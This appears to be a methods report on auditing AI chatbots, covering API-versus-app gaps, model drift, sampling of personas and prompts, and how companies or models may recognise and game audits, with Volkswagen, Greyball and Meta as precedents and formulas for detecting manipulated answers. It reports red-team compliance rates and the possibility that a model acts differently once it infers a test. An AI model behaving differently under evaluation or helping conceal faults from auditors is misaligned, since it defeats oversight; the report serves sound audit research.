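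The two assistants' scores for harmful and helpful behaviour were only moderately correlated (0.52), but the main pattern was the same with either assistant's scores and with GPT-5's.

### When the app serves another model

Steel and colleagues at McGill University ran into the same difficulty in a safety audit published in June 2026. A language model played a user determined to get harmful content, and another model judged whether the chatbot had fully complied. The audit therefore measured how often chatbots complied under red-teaming, not in ordinary use.

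| Service | Complied through the API | Complied in the app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Meta AI | No public API at the time | 5% |

ChatGPT's app looks considerably safer than its API, but the researchers tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the app mostly served a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5. The gap may come from protections OpenAI added to the app, from the different models, or from both.

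The researchers could have separated these explanations by sending the same attacks to GPT-5.3-mini and GPT-5.5 through the API, if OpenAI offered both there. If those models had complied about 62 percent of the time too, the app's protections would be the likely cause of the gap. If they had complied about 38 percent of the time, the choice of model would be enough to explain it. Whatever the cause, the 38 percent figure is a valid measurement of how often the app complied under attack.

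Gemini's gap is too small to interpret. Each system faced about 60 attacks, so five points is about three conversations. Meta AI's low rate came from a filter that blocked requests before the model could answer, so a test of the model alone would have missed that protection.

### Health answers

The route affects some parts of an answer more than others. In April 2026, Pu and colleagues sent their 50 patients' questions to both ChatGPT and the API. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were easier to read and longer, averaging 377 words compared with 268 through the API. An invitation to continue the conversation appeared in 98.0 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 70.7 percent of the API's.

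With GPT-5.4, the last two differences reversed. ChatGPT's answers were harder to read than the API's and invited the user to continue 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.7 percent for the API. Using the gap measured on GPT-5.3 to adjust API results for GPT-5.4 would have made those results less accurate.

The medical content differed much less. Two GPT-5.3 answers from the same route shared about 65 percent of the medical concepts they added to the question, compared with about 62 percent for two answers from different routes. Testing through the API was therefore a reasonable way to check which concepts an answer mentioned, but a poor way to check its length, tone or attempts to keep the user talking. It was also a poor way to check sources. GPT-5.4 answers from different routes shared only 10.9 percent of their cited webpages, compared with 17 to 18 percent for answers from the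 same route.

Some products have no API equivalent. In August, the researchers put the same 50 questions to ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for personal health questions. They selected it for every question, but it activated for only 42, because the other eight concerned somebody else's health. Its answers closely resembled those of ordinary ChatGPT, but the researchers did not use one of its main features, the ability to connect medical records.

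### Drift

A service may also change during an audit, or between an audit and its publication. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from mid-August and early October 2025 for the same 14 openings. In August, the ChatGPT-5 endpoint produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful, but by October it produced far more helpful behaviour than harmful. ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed, so a difference in the test probably doesn't explain the shift. The cause may be OpenAI's October 3 update, which changed how GPT-5 responded to users in distress.

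An app can change while the API stays the same. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of a claim that presented ethnic nationalism as evolutionary biology. In late October 2025, Grok 4's ratings on xAI's website ranged from 10 to 92 out of 100. Two weeks later they were between 70 and 75, while the API's average was still 24.8. xAI published no explanation for the change.

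By February 2026, a later model, Grok 4.1 Fast, gave the claim an average rating of 75 through the API. On the website, it answered 0 in 13 of 15 attempts and 40 and 42 in the other two. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 attempts on the website but rated it 25 every time through the API.

Testing under the same model name doesn't guarantee testing the same model, because some names are designed to refer to different versions over time. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* said that the API name "chat-latest" pointed to the fast "Instant" model then used in ChatGPT, and that the company regularly changed the version behind it. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists one update on June 24, and OpenAI made another on October 7. By then, OpenAI instead described "chat-latest" as the latest model for ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. A tester who used the name in July and another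 who used it in November may therefore have tested different models, and neither necessarily tested the one free users get.

A model name that includes a date is safer, but it doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to different ways of starting its reply, then looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

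That amounts to 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At this average rate, a three-month audit would have about a one-in-five chance of encountering a change. The method can't show whether a change matters to customers, since new hardware can also shift the probabilities. It also works only where the API returns those probabilities, as it did for 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests to many companies' models.

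Other methods need only the text of the model's replies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a search for prompts to which a model gives two replies almost equally often, because even a tiny change to the model then visibly alters how often it gives each one. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of ordinary prompts. A tester can do something similar in an app by asking the same few control questions at the start and end of each day. If the answers shift, the tester should analyse the results from before and after the change separately.

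### What a tester must record

A reader can't interpret an audit, and nobody can repeat it, without knowing exactly which service the tester used. The record should include the following for every conversation:

- The date and time, along with any updates the company announced during the audit. Pu and colleagues could show that their main data fell after an update to GPT-5.3 on March 16 and before the release of GPT-5.5 on April 23.
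- The route, whether that is the website, the phone app, the company's own API or a broker. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter when its results differed from the companies' own APIs by up to 10 points. Both the Princeton study of delusions and the McGill audit used it, so some of their gaps may come from the broker.
- The plan, because default settings depend on it. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that memory is on by default for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans but off for Team and Enterprise.
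- The model label, both the one the tester chose and any that the product displays with its reply. The tester should check it after each reply, since an app may switch models.
- The settings, including memory, web search, reasoning level and any instructions the tester added. For an API test, the tester should also record the temperature and state which settings were left at their defaults.
- The place, meaning the country and network. ChatGPT Health, for example, had its broad release in the United States in July 2026, so a tester elsewhere might not have had access to it.

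All the main models in these comparisons now have successors. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6 models to developers, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The old gaps therefore don't show how large the gap is for the new models, and anyone who relies on the API has to measure it again.

One affordable way to check whether the API and the app give the same results is to run the full audit through the API and repeat a random sample of it in the app. If the tester sends 200 different prompts by both routes and the results differ on 20 percent of them, the comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting an average gap of about 9 percentage points between the two routes. If the audit compares the names Greg and Jamal, the sample should include both messages from each pair, so the tester can check whether the difference between them is the same in the app.

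## Whose experience do the tests represent?

An audit's results apply to the services, users, messages, places and dates that the testers chose, and other choices can produce very different results. *Ecological validity* is the degree to which test results hold in real use. Testing a company's app instead of its API improves ecological validity, but the app may still treat a real customer differently from a tester with a blank account and a carefully written question.

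### Five samples in every audit

An auditor first chooses which services to test. According to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28 percent of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asks every chatbot the same number of questions, so Inflection's little-used Pi counts as much as ChatGPT. The figure is therefore an average across the chatbots tested, which may differ from the rate that the average user encounters.

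Testers also choose a *persona* (the kind of user they pretend to be) and the prompts that this user sends. The distressed 13-year-olds in CCDH's tests, for example, don't represent most teenagers.

Place and language also affect the results. For NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the answers repeated a false claim or failed to address it, a higher share than an English-only audit would have found.

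The size and direction of a language gap can depend on the topic. *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) describes two NewsGuard audits of the French chatbot. Le Chat repeated false claims about France more often in English (58 percent) than in French (40 percent). It repeated false claims about the war in Iran slightly more often in French (57 percent) than in English (50 percent), a difference of only two answers out of 30.

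The last choice is when to test. A chatbot that searches the web may repeat a rumour on Monday and correct it on Friday, after fact-checkers have written about it. *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, and that anyone who repeats the audit later will probably get different results. NewsGuard's figures therefore reflect the answers people get when they ask about a rumour early, as many do.

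### Crisis messages and ordinary ones

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 messages. Half are from a user in crisis, and the chatbot fails on 20 percent of them. The other half are ordinary questions, and it fails on 1 percent. The raw failure rate is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5%

If only 0.5 percent of the messages that customers really send are crisis messages, the auditor should weight the two rates accordingly:

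0.005 × 20% + 0.995 × 1% ≈ 1.1%

The 10.5 percent figure is an average across the two kinds of message and doesn't describe either one. It depends on the auditor's decision to split the prompts evenly. A 90 to 10 split would have given 18.1 or 2.9 percent, depending on which kind was more common.

The even split was still a sensible way to test. If the auditor had copied the real traffic, only about five of the 1,000 messages would have been crisis messages, too few to measure how often the chatbot fails on them. But publishing the raw average as the failure rate that customers experience would be a mistake.

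For anyone in crisis, the 20 percent failure rate matters more than the 1.1 percent. If customers send a million messages, 5,000 are crisis messages, and the chatbot fails on 1,000 of them. Any of those failures could contribute to a death, while a failure on an ordinary question may only spoil a recipe. People in crisis may also send many messages. If failures are independent, someone who sends ten has an 89 percent chance of at least one bad answer.

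The weighted rate would also be a poor target for the company. Halving the errors on ordinary questions would lower it from 1.1 to 0.6 percent without helping anyone in crisis. Eliminating every crisis failure would lower it only to 1.0 percent. An auditor should therefore report the rate for each kind of message as well as the weighted total.

Outsiders rarely know the right weights. If crisis messages were 2 percent of traffic instead of 0.5 percent, the overall rate would rise only to about 1.4 percent, but the number of people in danger could be four times as large. An auditor who has to guess can show the results for several plausible weights.

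OpenAI had the data to compare test results with real use for political bias. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that OpenAI's models showed moderate bias when the company sent them emotionally charged prompts. When OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real traffic, it estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias.

That percentage is so low partly because it is a share of all responses, including those about cooking and computer code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, the rate among political responses could be as high as 1 percent. OpenAI both defined and measured the bias, and outsiders can't check its estimate without access to the traffic.

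### The dispute over NewsGuard's prompts

NewsGuard tests each false claim with three personas. The "innocent" user asks about the claim neutrally, the "leading" user assumes it is true and asks for details, and the "malign" user wants help spreading it, for example by having the chatbot write a fake news story. With ten claims, this makes 30 prompts for each chatbot.

The reported failure rate depends largely on the mix of personas. In the English audit of Le Chat, the chatbot repeated a false claim in response to one of the ten innocent prompts, six of the leading ones and eight of the malign ones. Blachez reports the total as 50 percent. If 90 percent of the people who ask about such claims were innocent, 8 percent leading and 2 percent malign, the same answers would give a rate of about 15 percent. The rate for innocent users is very uncertain, because one failure in ten is compatible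 with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

Critics say the leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies that this is intentional, because some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe and propagandists use them to produce false stories in bulk. It says its monitoring has found real examples of all three kinds of user.

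*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, criticizes a March 2025 NewsGuard report that chatbots repeated claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33 percent of answers. The researchers objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts or its scoring scheme, had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had included among the 33 percent some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

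They then ran their own test on April 22, 2025. They entered 13 prompts on the websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 percent) supported the false claim, and Gemini gave two-thirds of those.

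Chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, 14 to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to the researchers' own obscure prompts. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite such sites when reliable outlets haven't covered a subject, and that ordinary users rarely encounter this.

The 33 and 5 percent figures measure different things. The studies used different prompts and chatbots, and the second took place after NewsGuard had drawn attention to the problem. They may also have scored borderline answers differently. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts an answer as misinformation even if it also urges caution, whereas the critics counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim.

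Neither side has data on how many people ask each kind of question, and the critics acknowledge that evidence about real use is limited. NewsGuard's examples show that some users ask leading or malign questions, which justifies testing for them, but the examples don't show that each group makes up a third of users.

Leading prompts probably belong in a test of typical use, since people often ask questions that assume something false. Malign prompts test for a different harm. Someone who orders a fake news story isn't misled by it, but the story's readers may be. A percentage that combines the two doesn't show how likely a chatbot is to mislead the person using it, so the separate rates that NewsGuard published for Le Chat are more useful than its headline figure.

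### New accounts and old ones

Auditors like new accounts because nothing in them can influence the answers. But most customers have used their accounts before, and a chatbot may draw on their saved memories, past chats or, in Gemini's case, Google searches.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 prompts and copy the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly through the API to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no history.

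Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. On all nine, the answers varied more between real users than between repeated API requests. When the prompt asked for companies, Tesla appeared in 93 percent of the API's answers but only 35 percent of the answers users received. For Patagonia, the figures were 91 and 37 percent. An auditor who relied on the API would have concluded that the chatbot recommended Tesla to nearly everyone.

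Personal history probably explains only part of the gap. The users were in the app and the comparison was with the API, so the app's hidden instructions and tools could also have contributed. The researchers could have separated the two causes by also sending the prompts from new accounts in the app. The later comparison of APIs and apps by Wang and colleagues can't settle the question, because it excluded personal history.

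Wang, Ho and Koyejo ran a further experiment entirely through the API. They simulated ten users by placing real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, before each of 514 exam questions. On 23 percent of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one simulated user an answer it had not given in ten attempts without any history. Gemini did so on 25 percent, and it always scored lower with a history than without one. The conversations were unrelated to the exam questions, so even irrelevant history can affect accuracy.

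Replacing the history with a short description of the user didn't reproduce real accounts either. On the recommendation questions, it tended to make the answers vary more than they did between real users. An auditor who tells a model "the user is a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio" may therefore overestimate how much the chatbot personalises its answers.

The lack of history also matters for name audits, because the account name may never reach the model. OpenAI researchers reported in 2024 that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15 percent of chats, usually because it had saved the name from an earlier chat.

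### What real users leave out

People who write test scripts usually know the right answer and which facts matter, while real customers often know neither. In the Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. When the researchers gave the full text to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time.

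The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked each to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of the scenarios. They randomly assigned participants to use one of the three models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was most often a search engine or a trusted health website.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
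| Language model playing the patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used the models were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who didn't. The two groups were about equally likely to choose the right level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out facts that the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. The models named a relevant condition in roughly 70 percent of conversations, but they usually suggested wrong ones as well, and people often failed to pick the right one.

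Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The simulated patients did much better than real people, and their results were a poor guide to where real people would struggle. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to the human participants' success, and their success at choosing the level of care was only weakly related. They were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none.

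The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. They may be better at asking about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned, so the size of the gap is out of date. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone who is really ill may describe them more fully or, if frightened, less clearly. But people may still leave out information that a better model needs. Simulated users are still common in audits, including several of the studies of teenagers and mental health described earlier, and the failure rates in those studies may not apply to real people.

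Asking a language model to judge the answers from a user's point of view doesn't solve the problem. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers interviewed people about research reports that an AI system had personalised for them. They then gave four language models information about each person and asked the models to predict which parts that person had liked. The models did no better than always guessing the more common answer would have.

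Auditors can improve the tests at little expense by giving volunteers a situation rather than a script. For example, an auditor can show 100 people the same medical scenario, collect the first message each would send, and use those messages as the prompts. These prompts will leave out details the way real users' messages do.

### Volunteers who test at the same moment

Volunteers can also test systems from their own accounts. The best-known recent example concerned prices on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform that let retailers run pricing experiments with its Eversight software. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the investigation, which the think tank Groundwork Collaborative carried out with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union.

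The investigators ran five tests in September 2025, at three Safeway and two Target stores. In four tests, volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store for the same day, and added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts. The fifth group met in a conference room in Washington, D.C. Everyone took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying.

Because everyone shopped at the same time, the price differences could not be due to the store changing its prices between visits. Choosing in-store pickup or entering the same address removed differences in delivery. The shoppers in the conference room were also all in one place, and their results were similar to those from the video calls.

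Of the items tested, 74 percent had more than one price. One Safeway in Washington offered a dozen eggs at $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 and $4.79. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. The total for an identical cart varied by about 7 percent.

The investigators also compared prices by age, race, gender, income and, in some tests, previous use of Instacart. None of these explained the differences, which fits the company's statement that it assigned prices to customers at random. But the sample of 193 people across five tests was too small to rule out a modest effect. It was that small because more than half of the 437 participants sent incomplete or incorrect records.

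Those people were not typical shoppers. Many were Consumer Reports members, and all of them could manage a video call, a shopping app and screenshots at once. This hardly weakens the main finding, since two customers seeing different prices for the same eggs is enough to show that prices differ. But it would matter if someone used the sample to estimate how many Americans paid more.

Groundwork Collaborative calculated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7 percent of what Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it got an expensive cart instead of a cheap one every week. If Instacart assigned prices at random and changed the assignments often, the high and low prices a family got would largely cancel out.

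Before publication, Instacart told the investigators that only ten retail partners ran such tests, that the tests were short, and that most customers saw the standard price. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices and adding a charge, and said its tests on those prices had ended.

Instacart announced on December 22, 2025, that it was ending the whole programme, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). It said the tests had "missed the mark for some customers" but denied ever basing them on personal data, demographics or shopping behaviour. It also said that families shopping at the same store at the same time would now see the same item prices. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* credits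 the investigation for the change, which also followed action by legislators and regulators.

The company still offers promotions and discounts, and it had told the investigators that consumer brands may use behavioural data to target their promotions. A follow-up audit should therefore record both the listed price and what each customer would pay after discounts.

The same design would work for a chatbot if some volunteers repeated each question, to measure how much the answers vary by chance. But because volunteers' accounts have different histories, the design is better for measuring how much answers vary among real customers than for proving which trait caused a difference.

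### Real conversations

Volunteers supply real accounts, but the auditor still chooses the questions. An auditor can instead draw a random sample of questions from chat logs that users have agreed to share. Two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, contain messages that people sent to chatbots for their own purposes. However, people who know that researchers will see their messages may avoid private subjects such as debt, sex or suicide, so these collections may contain too few questions about them. The collections also go out of date as people find new uses for chatbots.

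*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) used OpenAI's own logs rather than public ones. The data included 1.1 million English prompts that paying ChatGPT users had sent between late 2023 and January 9, 2024. The OpenAI researchers took the first message of a chat and generated new answers to it as if the user had a different name. They didn't replay whole conversations, because a user's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply.

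A language model then compared the answers given to users with male and female names, or with names typical of different racial groups, without being told which user had received which answer. It judged whether the difference would reinforce a harmful stereotype. One public prompt asked for "5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT nearly always suggested engineering projects to Anthony, but only about half the time to Ashley. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some", which shows how much a result can depend on one word in a prompt.

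A pair of answers can look like a stereotype by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed the stereotype, much as the housing studies did with their net measure.

The resulting rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent across random prompts. It was higher when users asked for a story, rising above 2 percent for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. People who rated answers to the public prompts agreed well with the language model about gender stereotypes but less well about racial ones, so the findings on race are less certain.

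An outside auditor who wrote only prompts about stories or careers could have found much more bias, and the result would have been correct for those prompts. Calculating the low overall rate requires knowing what people really ask. The rate also covers only one kind of bias. Swapping the name on the same message can't capture how real users with different backgrounds write differently and ask about different things.

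Only OpenAI can repeat the analysis on the private prompts, but outsiders can apply the method to public logs because the researchers published instructions for using the API to imitate how ChatGPT handles user profiles. That test would use real questions but artificial accounts, and differences between the API and the app would affect it.

An outside auditor can probably get closest to ordinary use by drawing questions from public logs and asking volunteers to send them from their own accounts. The auditor would still need the company to say how common each kind of question is. Wang, Ho and Koyejo want companies to go further by giving researchers anonymised user profiles, or synthetic ones with the same mix of traits, and explaining how personalisation works.

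## What if the company or the model recognises the test?

A tester whom the company recognises may get better service than other customers, or no service at all. The results then describe how the company treats testers. This can happen in four ways:

- The company identifies the tester and changes the service for that person.
- The company learns which questions testers ask and repairs only those answers.
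- An automatic check for bots, false identities or underage users blocks the test account, although nobody at the company knows that an auditor opened it.
- The model infers from the conversation that somebody is testing it, and behaves differently.

It can be harmless for a company to recognise a test, as when Humantic AI noticed it was being audited and only offered to collaborate. But companies in other industries have recognised tests and used that knowledge to mislead regulators for years.

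### Volkswagen and Greyball

Volkswagen equipped about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In normal driving, some of these vehicles emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

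Official vehicle tests took place in laboratories or testing stations, where conditions differed from ordinary driving in ways that software could detect. Covert testing is a natural remedy because the tester uses the product where customers do, although companies can recognise covert testers too.

Uber started operating in Portland, Oregon, without permits in December 2014, and city officers tried to book rides through its app. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) quotes one officer's sworn statement about the evening of December 5. Within half an hour, the officer booked four rides from a concert hall, and the driver cancelled every time. Uber had tagged the officers' accounts with a software tool called Greyball. The company tagged 17 accounts in Portland, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and denied the officers 29 rides in two weeks.

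Reuters' *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017) reports that Greyball could ignore or cancel requests from places near enforcement agencies, or from accounts with credit cards that seemed to belong to government workers. It could also show the user that no cars were available. An officer who saw this on one evening could easily have mistaken it for bad luck. Greyball stayed secret until *The New York Times* exposed it in March 2017. Uber then promised to stop using it against regulators, and Portland imposed no fine.

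Portland also checked whether the evasion had continued after Uber got its permit in April 2015. In the city, its officers had posed as customers and booked rides through the app, so Uber could have sent its best drivers if it recognised them. At the airport, they had inspected drivers in the waiting area without using the app. Drivers failed the two kinds of inspection at similar rates and for similar reasons. The bureau found no sign of further evasion, but warned that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative".

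An auditor can make the same comparison with a chatbot by asking volunteers to send some of the test messages from accounts they have used for years. If the test accounts get much better answers, the company may have recognised them. The volunteers' account histories could also explain the difference, so it justifies further investigation but not yet an accusation.

### Repairing only what testers look at

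A company can influence an audit without identifying the testers if it knows where they look. In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of Facebook and Instagram ads, to see how well the company was dealing with scams. *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Interaksyon, describes Meta's response, based on internal documents. Meta's staff identified the top keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam ads in the library, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

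Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

A Meta spokesperson said there was nothing misleading about this, because the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. The deletions probably protected some people, but they also made the searches unreliable as a measure of how much fraud remained. Suppose Facebook carries 10,000 fraudulent advertisements and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the same searches will find none, although the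 total has fallen by only 5 percent.

A similar question arose over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that the summaries gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity, which could falsely reassure seriously ill people. According to *The Independent*'s "Google removes multiple AI health summaries", Google then removed the summaries for two of the searches, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". A search for "lft reference range" ("lft" is short for "liver function test") still produced a summary.

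Google said that it makes broad improvements when summaries miss context, and that its clinicians had found much of the information accurate. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the reworded searches also stopped producing summaries within hours of the follow-up story. That may have been a broader repair, but the newspaper had published the reworded searches too, so only unpublished searches could show whether it was. Removing a dangerous answer quickly is a sensible first step, and nothing in these reports shows that Google meant to mislead anyone.

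Before publishing, an auditor can prepare for the possibility that the company will fix only the chatbot's answers to the published questions. Suppose the auditor writes 200 questions, sends 100 chosen at random, and holds back the rest because the company's logs contain every question it receives. The chatbot fails on 40 of the questions sent, and the auditor publishes those 40. Because the split was random, the chatbot would probably have failed on about 40 of the unsent questions too.

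After the company announces a repair, the auditor sends all 200 questions. If the chatbot now fails on 2 of the published questions and 38 of the reserve questions, the company has fixed only the published examples. Failures on 2 published and 5 reserve questions would suggest a general repair. The auditor should still explain what kind of fault to look for, as the Rufus researchers did with the missing "is", or the company may be unable to fix the cause. The auditor can use the reserve questions only once, because sending them reveals them to the company.

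### How few answers need to change

A company that knows the test questions can hide a gap between two groups by changing very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, work out the minimum. Changing one answer moves that group's success rate by 1 divided by the number of questions from the group, so a change in the smaller group has the largest effect. Let d be the true gap, ε the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, and n_min the number of questions from the smaller group. The company must then change at least

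m = (d − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. If an audit has 400 questions, half from each group, hiding one percentage point takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 changes. If only 40 of the questions come from the smaller group, a single change is enough. Matched pairs have the advantage here, because their two groups are always equal in size.

In the earlier example of 200 matched pairs, the leasing chatbot offered tours to Greg 7 points more often than to Jamal. Changing four answers could be enough to protect the company, although erasing the gap would take 14. If the chatbot gave Jamal a tour in four of the 24 pairs where only Greg had got one, the gap would shrink to 5 points, the McNemar statistic would fall from 5.8 to 3.3, and the result would no longer be statistically significant.

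An auditor can try to catch such changes with *check questions*, for which the auditor already knows what answer the system gives ordinary users. Suppose the company changes m of the n answers in the audit, and the auditor has k check questions among them. Let q be the chance that a check question looks no different to the company from the rest. The probability that at least one check question exposes the manipulation is

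1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

If two in 400 answers are changed and the company can't recognise the check questions (q = 1), 20 check questions give about a 10 percent chance of detection, and 100 give about 39 percent. If the company can recognise half of the check questions, the chance with 100 falls to about 22 percent.

The formula treats each check as an independent draw. If the auditor checks 100 different questions out of the 400, the exact chance is slightly higher, about 44 percent. But reaching 95 percent would require knowing the true answers to about 310 of the 400 questions, and an auditor who knew that many would have little need for the audit. Larger deceptions are easier to catch. If the company changed 14 answers to erase Greg's whole advantage, checking 100 questions would expose the deception about 97 percent of the time.

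These calculations suit software that always gives the same yes-or-no answer to the same question. With a chatbot, the auditor would have to repeat each check question, both in the audit and as an ordinary user, and compare the rates. The calculations also assume that the company knows which questions belong to the audit, which a covert tester tries to prevent.

### Which defences need the company's help?

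The simplest defence is to make the tests resemble ordinary use, which needs no help from the company. Questions taken from public chat logs and sent from volunteers' own accounts are harder to recognise as a test. However, the auditor rarely learns whether the company or the model recognised them anyway.

Auditors can also use prior knowledge of the likely answers without the company's help. If a landlord's public listing shows that an apartment is available, a tester can tell that a leasing chatbot is wrong to say it isn't. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled examples in this way. If a system's answers differ from the labels more often than a good model's would, the auditor suspects manipulation.

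The auditor must keep the examples secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows exactly what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest. In their experiments with US census data and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the number of examples rose from 100 to 5,000, the company could still hide part of the gap in three of the four cases they present. The exception was judging whether a person in a photograph was smiling, which models do accurately enough that altered answers stand out.

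That was a deliberately harsh test, in which the company received all the questions at once and knew they came from an auditor. But it concerned yes-or-no decisions, and an auditor has much vaguer expectations about a long chatbot reply, which leaves more room to hide a difference.

Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger defence, a hidden test set, which works as follows:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large list of questions.
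2. The company answers all of them and commits itself to the answers, so that it can't alter them later.
3. The auditor picks some of the questions at random and retrieves the answers by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones.

When an auditor hides the test set in a longer list of questions, the company can't concentrate its changes on the ones that count. In one simulation, a company tried to hide half of a racial gap in predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. When it knew which questions counted, it had to change 39 answers, and 50 check questions exposed it 68 percent of the time. When the test set was hidden in a list twice as long, it changed 156 answers, and the check questions exposed it 90 percent of the time. But where the gap was small and one group made up only 8 percent of the data, hiding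 the test set raised the chance of detection only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent.

This defence depends on the company's cooperation, so it loses the main advantage of covert testing. The company knows an audit is under way, and it could answer the whole list with a fairer model than the one its customers use. The protocol therefore suits a regulator that can compel a company to take part. Covert testing could still help, because the regulator needs check questions whose real answers it already knows, and testers posing as customers can collect those answers.

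Several independent auditors can also share the work without the company's help. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each auditor sends its own questions and shares only four totals: how many questions it asked about each of two groups, and how many of those got a favourable answer. A hospital or an employer could then take part without revealing anyone's records. Adding up the totals gives the same gap between the groups as one large audit would.

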